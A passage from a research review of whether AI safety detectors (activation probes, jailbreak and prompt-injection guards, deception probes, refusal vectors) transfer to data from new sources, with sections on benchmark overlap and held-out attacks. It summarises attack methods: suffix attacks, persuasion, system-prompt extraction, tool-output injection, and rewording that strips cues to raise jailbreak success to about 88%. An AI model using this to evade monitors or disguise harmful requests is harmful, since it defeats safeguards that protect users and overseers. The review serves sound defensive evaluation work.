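The seventh remedy removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset and lowered the score by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. Scores on individual datasets changed much more, rising 21.4 points on LLMail and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. The dataset directions evidently also carry information about attacks. Fomin describes this as consistent with an overlap between dataset and attack directions, but not as proof that the overlap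 causes the gap.

The size of the gap is much better established than its cause. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features on Llama, the mean AUC on mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. If those features alone had caused the poor transfer, removing them should have helped. Fomin suggests that other features took their place, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Deception probes and cases of good transfer

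Probes for deception show a similar gap. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a probe on each of six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. The average AUC was 0.983 on the dataset a probe was trained on and 0.732 on the other five. In 6 of the 30 cross-dataset tests, the AUC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

The information a probe needs is often present even when the probe misses it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception, using a smaller Llama model. It obtained AUCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other datasets, while probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Restricting the original probe to between 8 and 15 directions, selected for each new dataset, raised the two lower scores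 by more than 0.2. The original training data therefore contained a transferable direction that ordinary training had not found. These gains are an upper bound because the selection used labels from the test domain.

More varied training data can help. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five datasets and tested each on the sixth, the average AUC rose from 0.732 to 0.850. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports good transfer among five types of true and false statement, but a probe trained on a set of "expectation-inverted" lies scored only about 0.28 on those five types. Training on every domain gave high scores on all of them. This shows that one direction can fit all the datasets, but not that it would fit a new one, because no domain was held out.

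Al Zami and colleagues also tried a direction that needs no labelled lies and is more like a steering vector. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between its average activations in the two roles. On Llama this direction had an average AUC of 0.916 across datasets. It also transferred better than single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen its AUC was 0.453, compared with 0.559 for the probes. The Llama result needs some care because nearly all the lies in one dataset are false denials of knowledge, and a rule that flags any denial scores 0.916 on that dataset without using activations. When that dataset was excluded, a probe trained on all the remaining datasets did as well as the role-play direction.

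Other papers that report good transfer differ in how far their test data is from their training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations. The best probe averaged above 0.95 on development datasets from other sources, but those datasets were also used in choosing it. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, all the lies followed one template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

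Some concepts also need more data than others, so a small calibration set is riskier for some behaviours. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares three kinds of probe on held-out suites. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUC by a few hundredths for the harmful-reply and high-stakes probes, but by up to 0.21 for the instruction-following probes.

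Test data can influence which probe is selected even when it is kept out of training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) evaluates deception probes on ten datasets not used in training, but it selects the best all-round probe using 50 responses from each of three of those datasets. The other seven therefore give a cleaner estimate of that probe's performance.

### High AUC, low detection

AUC averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has a single threshold, usually set to keep false alarms low. The high-stakes probe had a mean AUC above 0.95, but it caught only 43% of cases when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The best language model used as a judge caught 55%.

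Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* with 12 families of jailbreak. They trained a linear probe on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts that included none of the test attacks. The table gives the average share of attacks the probe caught with thresholds set on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. The last column gives false alarms on ToxicChat with a 5% threshold set on Dolly, a set of curated instructions.

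| Model | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% | False alarms with the Dolly threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 36% | 71% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 42% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 29% | 51% | 17% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 19% | 40% | 16% |

On 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, a threshold set on Dolly prompts for a 5% false-alarm rate would give between 1,200 and 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 500. The probe had not been trained on these calibration prompts, but some of its benign training prompts also came from Dolly. It had learned to give prompts of that kind low scores, so a threshold set on Dolly was too low for other traffic.

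A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. Another detector, MTK, had an AUC of 0.942 for one attack family on Llama 2. It caught 11% of those attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A reader couldn't tell from the AUC alone which result to expect. One evaluation, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes under the name Gate AI, addresses this by combining leave-one-dataset-out testing with a single low false-alarm threshold for all datasets.

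Text-based detectors have the same problem as probes, which read activations. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 released prompt-injection detectors of this text-based kind. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. It caught 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent using tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not the attacks that Liu used for testing. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were essentially unrelated.

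Liu also separated the effect of training on an attack from the effect of training on its context. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attacks from InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on the attack text gave no visible advantage, though with only nine unfamiliar attacks, the test could have missed a modest difference. Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its data and theirs. It had trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, so it probably did well partly because the benchmarks use a similar format.

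### Harm monitors against the model's own refusals

A detector of harmful requests adds little protection if it catches only the requests that the model would refuse anyway. The model's own refusals are therefore a useful baseline, and they require no extra monitor. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (October 2026) compared 38 detectors with this baseline on 15 models. They use "latent" for monitors that read activations.

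On new prompts from the training sources, every such monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998. Mishra and colleagues collected 2,248 requests whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. Some harmful requests included a persuasive justification, and some harmless ones asked for ways to "assassinate" procrastination. On these requests, the median AUC of Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, fell to 0.62. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.75.

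The researchers matched the number of false alarms so that they could compare a monitor fairly with refusal. A typical model refused about 24 of the 536 harmless requests, so they set the monitor's threshold to flag the same number and counted how many harmful requests it caught. The table gives medians across the models, and its last column counts the models where the difference was statistically clear. The probe and the sentence-embedding classifier were trained on 2,000 examples per class.

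| Detector | Where it reads | Harmful requests caught | Models where it beat / lost to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | – | 32% | – |
| Latent Guard | End of the request | 23% | 0 / 12 |
| Latent Guard | Just before the reply | 44% | 12 / 0 |
| Refusal direction | End of the request | 25% | 1 / 7 |
| Refusal direction | Just before the reply | 45% | 11 / 1 |
| Linear probe | End of the request | 32% | 1 / 1 |
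| Linear probe | Just before the reply | 30% | 1 / 7 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text only | 35% | 1 / 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text only | 40% | 9 / 2 |

Two monitors did well just before the reply, but by then the model has largely settled whether to refuse. To find out whether they were reading harm or that decision, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. They measured how well each model's monitor predicted its own model's refusals and combined the two results:

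Π = AUC(A's monitor, A's refusals) + AUC(B's monitor, B's refusals) − 1

If both monitors gave each request the same score, a score that was right about A would be wrong about B, so the two AUCs would add up to 1 and Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each monitor's scores track its own model. For the refusal direction, the median Π was 0.15 at the end of the request and 0.44 just before the reply. Every detector of this kind with a Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal in most of the models where the difference was clear, and none with a Π of 0.18 or less did so consistently.

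The best latent monitors were therefore mostly detecting that the model was about to refuse. They detected attacks better than the refusals themselves did, partly because the researchers had identified refusals by matching phrases, the method that agreed poorly with experts in earlier work. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals worded differently. The monitors also caught some real compliance, but they tended to miss the same persuasive requests that the model failed to refuse.

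The one exception came when Mishra and colleagues set the false-alarm rate using only harmless requests with alarming words. Probes trained on many examples then caught far more than refusal did, and they did so without tracking the model's decision. But at the same thresholds, they also flagged more than half of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

### From reading activations to changing them

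The most secure lesson from these experiments for steering is that a high score on a random split is weak evidence of how a refusal vector will perform on data from other sources, just as it is for a probe. This is because calibration sets for refusal vectors also usually take each class from a different source.

The size of the detector gap does not carry over as easily to steering vectors. A shortcut adds directly to a probe's score, but in a steering vector it matters only if the rest of the model responds to it. A component that encodes email formatting could ruin a detector and have almost no effect on refusal. A probe's direction may also differ from the difference in means. Mishra and colleagues found a cosine of 0.999 between the two when the probe was trained on about 200 examples, but only 0.2 to 0.3 with 4,000 examples. Fomin's probes, trained on far more data, may therefore be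 poor approximations of a difference in means. Fomin also tested a method based on class averages, which was right on 76.0% of prompts from left-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for the probe. Its gap can't be calculated because there is no cross-validated score for it.

A good intervention can be a limited detector, and the refusal direction is an example. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing it makes models comply with harmful requests. As a monitor, however, it mainly indicates whether the model is about to refuse. Its detection score on a new benchmark would fall if the model failed to recognise the benchmark's harmful requests as harmful, even if the direction still controlled refusal.

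Al Zami and colleagues compared detection and steering with the same directions in a small experiment on Llama. They gave the model 27 scenarios with an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding their role-play direction lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means full disclosure. An earlier version of that direction, which had transferred less well as a detector, had the same effect. The direction of a supervised probe lowered disclosure by only 0.09, with a 95% interval that included zero. The probe and the role-play direction had detected held-out lies about equally well, with AUCs of 0.971 and 0.977, so their detection scores did not predict that only the role-play direction would clearly change what the model disclosed. The steering result is tentative because a single AI assistant rated the answers and the researchers tested only one steering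 strength.

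## Shared prompts and shared wording across safety benchmarks

Researchers often build a new safety benchmark partly from older ones, so two benchmarks can contain some of the same prompts. Researchers who calibrate a vector on one and test it on the other may therefore reuse some of the calibration prompts in the test. Even if the benchmarks share no prompts, their wording may be so similar that the test is hardly stricter than one that randomly splits a single benchmark.

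### Benchmarks with common ancestors

Several later collections draw on AdvBench and HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, list StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench among them. They give a count only for StrongREJECT, which took 25 of its 313 prompts directly from AdvBench.

So few copies cannot distort a score much. Suppose a vector calibrated on all of AdvBench makes a model comply with all 25 copied requests and with 60% of the other 288. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT would be 63.2%, and deleting the copies would lower it to 60%. The larger problem is that test data from independent sources are hard to find. The table lists four tests on outside collections and what is known about how each collection relates to the calibration data.

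| Method tested | Harmful calibration prompts | Test prompts | Known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 | JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench is a derivative of AdvBench or HarmBench |
| HARC | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | The same |
| Latent Guard | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | A mixture that includes StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT copied 25 AdvBench prompts |
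| REACT | Data released with CAST | StrongREJECT | No identical prompts |

Arditi and colleagues filtered out copies, but JailbreakBench is still related to the collections they used for calibration and selection, so it is less independent than readers might assume from its separate name.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that fine-tunes a model so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues computed the defence's directions from 300 AdvBench prompts and tested it on JailbreakBench requests disguised by four kinds of attack. They checked three other training collections for test prompts but list no such check for AdvBench.

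Mishra and colleagues say the mixture in the third row comes from sources that no training prompt uses. The collections do have different names, but some StrongREJECT prompts originally came from AdvBench. A rule that keeps similar prompts on the same side of a split should have caught any such copies. The REACT test looks the most independent of the four, although its calibration data follow SORRY-Bench's list of topics.

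### Five checks for shared prompts

Suppose the cooking assistant's calibration set contains "How long should I boil an egg?" The test set contains the earlier paraphrase, "What is the right boiling time for an egg?", and a different question in similar words, "How long should I fry an egg?" A good check would flag the paraphrase but not the frying question.

The simplest check is a normalised exact match. The researcher removes differences in capitals, spacing and sometimes punctuation, then looks for identical prompts. The overlap table for REACT comes from this kind of check, which finds only copies.

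The next check looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A common measure is containment:

containment = runs shared with the calibration prompt / all runs in the test prompt

Jaccard similarity ignores word order and compares the two sets of words:

Jaccard = words in both prompts / words in either prompt

To measure embedding similarity, a researcher uses a separate language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then computes the cosine between the two lists. A person or a language model can also read both prompts and judge whether they contain the same request.

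| Check against "How long should I boil an egg?" | "What is the right boiling time for an egg?" | "How long should I fry an egg?" |
|---|---|---|
| Identical after normalising | No | No |
| Three-word runs shared | 0 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Jaccard similarity | 2/14 = 0.14 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Embedding similarity | Probably high | Probably high |
| Same request, to a careful reader | Yes | No |

Both word-based measures wrongly score the frying question as closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Embeddings would probably detect the paraphrase, but they might flag the frying question too. Golchin and Wetter note that there is no accepted threshold for high similarity, so they measured the GSM8K mathematics problems in the same way for comparison.

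A reader can tell the two questions apart, but comparing 128 calibration prompts with 400 test prompts would mean reading 51,200 pairs. A researcher would normally use a faster check to choose which pairs to read. If that check counts shared words, it will miss the paraphrase, and the researcher won't read that pair.

Model judges also make mistakes. Mishra and colleagues had one model make harmless instructions sound alarming by changing a word or two, and had a second model check that the request was unchanged and still harmless. They read ten of the approved pairs and found about two weak ones, though a sample of ten gives only a rough error rate.

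Overlap checks can miss disguised prompts. If someone places the egg question inside a story with 100 different words, the Jaccard similarity is at most about 0.07, even though all five of the question's three-word runs are still there. Searching a training set for the whole disguised prompt would find nothing, even if the set contained the plain question. HARC and AlphaSteer both compared disguised prompts with training data, so their checks have this weakness. Comparing the undisguised requests would be a better test.

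### What audits have found

Two audits show how much overlap can vary between benchmarks. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained small language models on safety-related text, then checked that text for prompts from their refusal tests. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) audited the training data of a guard model that labels Russian and English messages as safe or unsafe.

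| Test prompts | Training data | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Safety corpus | 2 of 520 (0.4%) |
| XSTest, unsafe half | Safety corpus | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| BeaverTails | Safety corpus | 196 of 1,000 (19.6%) |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | Guard model's data | 21.3% |
| Russian prompt injections | Guard model's data | 27.1% |
| The same injections in English | Guard model's data | 0.07% |
| S-Eval attacks | Guard model's data | 10.0% |
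| ToxicChat | Guard model's data | 3.2% |

BeaverTails overlaps with the safety corpus because it was one of the corpus's sources. Of the 196 overlapping prompts, 185 were exact matches. A researcher who knew where the corpus came from could have predicted the overlap before searching for it.

The Aegis-2.0 result is more surprising, because Oblakov and colleagues had checked candidate training data against that test set and removed matches while building the corpus. However, at the stage that supplied most of the data, they removed only exact matches of at least 40 characters, so some overlap could remain. A stricter rule would have deleted too many of the harmless Russian prompts that they had paired with harmful ones on the same topic. An earlier rule, based on runs of four characters, had removed between 92% and 96% of the candidates.

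The low figure for the English injections is almost certainly misleading. Both versions are translations of the same 4,417 attacks, and the repository those attacks came from was also a source of training data. The audit detected shared words only within one language, so it could not match a Russian sentence with its English equivalent.

Overlap did not always inflate the scores. On Aegis-2.0, the guard model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms, was 0.8229. Removing 199 exact matches from the test raised it only to 0.8230, and removing every prompt with at least 50% containment lowered it to 0.809. On S-Eval, the overlap occurred only in one family of attacks. Removing that family lowered the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 78.4%, partly because the remaining attacks were of different kinds.

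Removing copied prompts from a test can show whether they were easier than the others, but not whether training on them made the others easier too. The guard caught 99.9% of the Russian injections, and the figure hardly changed when Oblakov and colleagues removed the overlapping ones. They still do not treat it as an independent estimate, since the model had seen part of the set in training. The same problem arises when a steering vector's calibration prompts come from the same repository as the test. Deleting the copies still leaves closely related prompts in the test, and only recalibrating the vector without that repository would remove its influence.

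### Grouping near-duplicates before splitting

Near-duplicates within one collection cause a similar problem when a researcher splits it into calibration and test sets. Suppose she randomly assigns AdvBench's 520 prompts to a calibration set of 420 and a test set of 100, the sizes used for AlphaSteer. If a test prompt has one near-duplicate, that duplicate has an 81% chance of being in the calibration set. If it has two, the chance that at least one is in the calibration set is 96%.

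The remedy is to put similar prompts into groups first and then assign whole groups. Mishra and colleagues call these leak groups, and include three kinds of relative:

- minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in a small detail, often the one that makes a request harmful;
- a rewritten prompt and the original it came from;
- near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8.

They assign each group to the training or test side by hashing, a calculation that always gives the same random-looking result for the same input. Prompts collected from real users always go on the test side. Their software also checks that no training file shares a group with a test file.

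The second item in the list matters because word overlap misses most thorough rewrites. The egg paraphrase has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.14 with the original question, but the researcher who wrote it knows which question it came from. If two people wrote the same request independently, there would be no such record, and the rule would miss the match unless they used nearly the same words.

A threshold of 0.8 is also stricter for short prompts than for long ones. If two prompts each contain n different words and differ in one, their word-set similarity is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which reaches 0.8 only when n is at least 9. Two questions with fewer than nine different words each therefore stay separate if they differ in one word. This correctly separates a question about boiling an egg from one about frying an egg, but it also separates questions about boiling rice and cooking rice, which ask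 nearly the same thing.

How much this matters depends on how repetitive a collection is, and AdvBench is very repetitive. Golchin and Wetter measured embedding similarity within AdvBench and HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts had a near-duplicate, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts had no near-duplicate, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GSM8K's mathematics problems are short stories with different people and objects, while AdvBench prompts are short commands that often open alike. But the difference is too large for this to explain all of it, and the near-duplicates that Golchin and Wetter print are essentially the same request.

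Keeping one prompt from each group of near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 reduced AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207. Near-duplicates affect the precision of a score as well as the fairness of a split. If they always succeed or fail together, the full set provides at most as much information as 207 independent prompts. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would then be at least 3.5 percentage points, rather than the 2.2 expected from 520 independent prompts.

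The evidence on HarmBench is less clear. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of its prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in the matching GSM8K sample. Yet the reduction at 0.9 removed none of the 200 HarmBench prompts. Either nearly all the similar pairs fall between those two thresholds, or the reduction did not work the same way on HarmBench.

### Shared wording after deduplication

Two benchmarks can share wording even if they have no prompts in common. Golchin and Wetter counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, and found that many of them express bad intentions. They call these expressions triggering cues. They include words that are negative in themselves, such as "steal", and phrases made of neutral words that become incriminating only in context, such as "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers would seldom be so explicit.

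They then had a language model reword the requests so that the cues disappeared but the intent remained, and tested ten models on both versions. The table gives the average attack success rate:

| Benchmark | Original wording | Cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 207 prompts | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench, 200 prompts | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT, 288 prompts | 3.5% | 88.1% |

The StrongREJECT row is the most relevant to cross-dataset tests. Golchin and Wetter developed the rewording on the other two benchmarks, and they removed the 25 prompts that StrongREJECT shares with AdvBench. The result was still almost the same as on AdvBench, so the benchmarks evidently have something in common besides those prompts.

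The cue words probably don't explain the whole increase. The rewording also changed other things about the requests, and the judge scored the two versions under different instructions. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers. These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a rise of more than 68 points on every benchmark.

Mishra and colleagues found a smaller effect with milder changes. Their typical model refused 94% of harmful prompts held out from the curated training sources, but only 65% of SORRY-Bench requests reworded as questions or in slang, dialect, technical terms or misspellings. The two sets contain different requests, so some of the 29-point difference may come from their content. Llama Guard 3 was tested on the same requests with and without a persuasive argument around them. With the argument, it flagged only 11% of the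 requests it had flagged in plain form, but adding an argument changes more than style.

A refusal vector can transfer between benchmarks because it picks up cues they share, such as openly criminal language. If a vector calibrated on AdvBench responded mainly to that language, it would transfer well to HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and removing every duplicate prompt would not reveal its reliance on wording. A dataset shortcut normally hurts a detector on a new collection, but a shortcut that several collections share improves the score on all of them. This may be why Fomin's probe did better on AdvBench and HarmBench when one of the two remained in training.

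Nobody seems to have measured how much of a steering vector's transfer depends on such cues. One could test this by applying the frozen vector to original and reworded versions of the same requests from an outside dataset. Attack vectors would need particular care, because if the model already answers most of the reworded requests without the vector, there is little refusal to remove.

### Overlap with the model's own training data

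A test benchmark can overlap with the prompts used to calibrate a vector or with the model's training data. Only the first kind of overlap leaks test data into the vector, and a researcher can remove it by choosing other calibration or test prompts. Overlap with the training data affects what the unmodified model does, and it remains even if the calibration and test sets have nothing in common.

Suppose a researcher computes an attack vector from benchmark A and tests it on an unrelated benchmark, B. If the developer trained the model to refuse every prompt in B, the model might refuse those prompts more firmly than other harmful requests, which would make the vector look weaker than it is. If the developer trained on A instead, the vector might partly represent the model's response to familiar text and work less well on unfamiliar requests. Comparing the frozen vector with one recalibrated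 on B would help in the first case, as it does when benchmarks differ in difficulty for other reasons.

The two audits above concern this second kind of overlap, since both searched training data rather than calibration sets. Lu and colleagues could check for it because they had done the training themselves. They gave one copy of a partly trained model a final stretch of ordinary web text and another copy the safety corpus, then trained both in the same way to follow instructions. The two models then refused harmful prompts at similar rates, 89.5% for the web-text model and 88.2% for the safety-text model. Further training aimed at helpfulness lowered the web-text model's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text model's by only 24.0.

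These figures exclude the overlapping test prompts. The difference was 16.2 points on XSTest, where only three prompts had overlapped, and 5.2 on BeaverTails, where 196 had. Memorised prompts therefore cannot explain the difference, and exposure to safety text affected refusal well beyond the prompts in that text. Lu and colleagues found that projecting the two models' activations onto a refusal direction did not cleanly separate the models, despite their difference in refusal.

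Golchin and Wetter suspect that commercial developers' safety training relies on the same cues as the public benchmarks, because removing the cues worked on models from many companies. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a model could learn to associate openly criminal language with refusal from any safety data, without having seen AdvBench or HarmBench.

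## Held-out behaviours, attacks, models and adaptive attackers compared

A red-team test combines a harmful request, often an attack that disguises it, and a model that responds. Researchers can change any of these and keep the others the same. Switching benchmarks mainly changes the requests, including their wording and origin, and often leaves the attack and the model unchanged. Other held-out tests change something else, so they support different claims.

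### Held-out behaviours

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AdvBench, fitted one adversarial suffix to 25 harmful behaviours and tested it on 100 others. On Vicuna, the suffix succeeded on 100% of the fitted behaviours and 98% of the held-out ones. On Llama 2, it succeeded on 88% and 84%. These results are good evidence that the suffix did not overfit to those 25 behaviours. But all the behaviours came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates.

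HarmBench provides a fixed split of its 510 behaviours, with 100 for validation and 410 for testing. This stops researchers from choosing a split that happens to favour their method. The field as a whole can still overfit, because if many groups score their methods on the same 410 behaviours and publish only the best, they are collectively selecting on the test set.

A test set with many prompts can also cover only a few behaviours. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in SAA, a published family of suffix attacks, all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. They therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests and tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. At a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, MTK caught 11.4% of the original prompts and 11.2% of the new ones on Llama 2. On Llama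 3, it caught 0.2% of the original prompts and 0.7% of the new ones.

The low scores therefore extended beyond one request. Removing the suffixes from the 850 prompts raised detection to 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3, so MTK missed these prompts because of the suffixes. A test that varied only the behaviours and included no suffixes would have shown high detection and missed this weakness.

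### Held-out attacks

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, tested new content separately from new attacks. They studied attempts to make an application reveal its hidden instructions or private documents. Their detector, LeakGauge, appends a fixed sentence about disclosing that material to the input. A small network then turns the probabilities the model assigns to each token of that sentence into a risk score.

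The researchers reserved 30% of the protected texts and 30% of the attack templates, which gave them three held-out tests: new texts with familiar attacks, familiar texts with new attacks, and both new. They also tried a simpler detector that omits the added sentence and reads the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. The table gives the AUC of both for attacks on hidden instructions, with Llama 4 Scout as the model:

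| Test | LeakGauge | Simpler detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar texts and attacks in new pairings | 0.976 | 0.983 |
| New texts | 0.947 | 0.986 |
| New attacks | 0.974 | 0.557 |
| Both new | 0.950 | 0.545 |

A researcher who held out only the protected texts would have chosen the simpler detector, which does hardly better than guessing on new attacks. That detector probably learned the wording of the training attacks.

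Detectors need to be tested on new texts and new attacks together because the combined drop in performance is not always the sum of the separate drops. For attacks on private documents with a large Qwen model, new texts lowered the simpler detector's AUC by 0.044 and new attacks lowered it by 0.076. Together they lowered it by 0.167, more than the sum of 0.120.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, tested every combination of training attack and test attack. MEMBRANE is a guard that screens requests with the help of a memory. Each entry describes a type of attack and the similar but innocent requests that the guard should allow. The researchers filled the memory with examples of one attack, froze it and tested it on each of six attacks, using harmful behaviours that had not appeared in the memory. Their main score combines the share of harmful requests blocked, H, with the share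 of benign requests admitted, B:

F1 = 2HB / (H + B)

On HarmBench behaviours, the guard's average F1 was 92.8% when the training and test attacks matched and 80.8% when they differed, so it retained 87% of its score. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, its average F1 fell from 79.0% to 69.5%, so it retained 88%.

These percentages overstate the transfer because the guard already scored fairly high without any memory. A retained share of a score means little without that baseline. In a separate experiment, the guard alone scored 60.5% on HarmBench and 71.5% on AgentHarm. Relative to those scores, memory of a different attack produced about 63% of the possible gain on HarmBench and none on AgentHarm. This comparison is rough because the baselines come from a later version of the system and include some undisguised requests.

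High detection of an unseen attack can also come from indiscriminate refusal. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a guard on five attacks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each attack. The guards let through only 0.9% of the harmful requests on average, but they refused 17.5% to 20.4% of the benign ones. They also refused 94.1% of the innocent requests in the hard part of OR-Bench, so their success on new attacks came largely from refusing more requests of every kind.

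Detection results can depend heavily on whether an attack is unseen. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious examples with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a newly discovered attack can therefore weaken a detector against other families, which only a test on those families would reveal.

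### Whether the held-out families really differ

As with benchmarks, two attack families with different names may be closely related. Three of the twelve families in the MTK tests are versions of one persuasion attack, each written by a different language model. A researcher who held out one version and trained on the other two would learn little about new kinds of attack.

The MEMBRANE results suggest how much a relative can help. The table compares F1 on HarmBench behaviours when the memory included the tested attack with F1 when it contained only the other five:

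| Attack | Type | Attack included | Attack withheld | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Repeated refinement of a prompt | 89.5 | 88.5 | 1.0 |
| TAP | Repeated refinement of a prompt | 93.4 | 90.1 | 3.3 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting inside another task | 97.8 | 91.6 | 6.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Strategies learned from past successes | 87.4 | 79.6 | 7.8 |
| FlipAttack | Scrambled text | 98.1 | 89.7 | 8.4 |
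| PAP | Persuasion | 85.0 | 69.0 | 16.0 |

PAIR and TAP, the two refinement attacks, lost the least, and when either was withheld, the memory still contained a close relative. The memories in the last comparison also held fewer examples, drawn from 28 behaviours instead of 80, which may account for part of every loss. This difference in size doesn't obviously explain why PAIR and TAP lost so much less than persuasion.

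*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect results on held-out attack families. Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for people who extract an application's hidden instructions through a long series of queries. It links similar queries into a graph, which a neural network then classifies. In each of four rounds, the researchers trained the network on three attack families and tested it on the fourth. Recall averaged 99.98%, with no false alarms.

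The families differ in how they generate queries. One paraphrases, one optimises, one uses a trained attacking agent and one mutates existing prompts. But the network receives only the pattern of links between queries and the strength of their similarities, not the queries themselves. All four attacks send many related queries, so the network's input for the held-out family probably resembled its input for the others. The result is good evidence that AdvGuard can recognise a new attack that sends many related queries, but much weaker evidence about attacks that don't, such as one that succeeds with a single query.

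AdvGuard's results were less striking in other tests. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attack queries into ordinary traffic, recall ranged from 91% to 100%, with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.4%. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which have a different purpose from the attack queries, recall was 93.65% and the false-alarm rate was 10.11%. The full system also includes a classifier for individual prompts, so these tests didn't measure the graph network alone.

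A family is better defined by what the detector observes. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions in which an AI agent used tools, some of them under attack. They sorted the attacks into 12 mechanics by the traces they leave, such as reading a credential file, rather than by how the malicious instruction arrived. Instructions that lead to the same mechanic can arrive in a poisoned file, on a web page or in a tampered tool, so holding out all the web pages would still leave that mechanic in the training data.

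King and colleagues combined the mechanics into seven groups based on published categories of security threat and held out one group at a time. They report that detectors generalised to unseen groups. However, the separation is incomplete. Three of the seven groups contain mechanics categorised as prompt injection, so holding out one of them leaves some prompt injection in training.

Attacks of a held-out type can still come from a dataset used in training. Fomin points out that an earlier detector, TaskTracker, was tested on held-out types of attack but was trained and tested within the same datasets. Such a detector could still use the kind of dataset shortcuts that leave-one-dataset-out testing exposed. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested LeakGauge more strictly, training it on attacks from one collection, Raccoon, and testing it on attacks from another, LeakDojo. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught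 96.3% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

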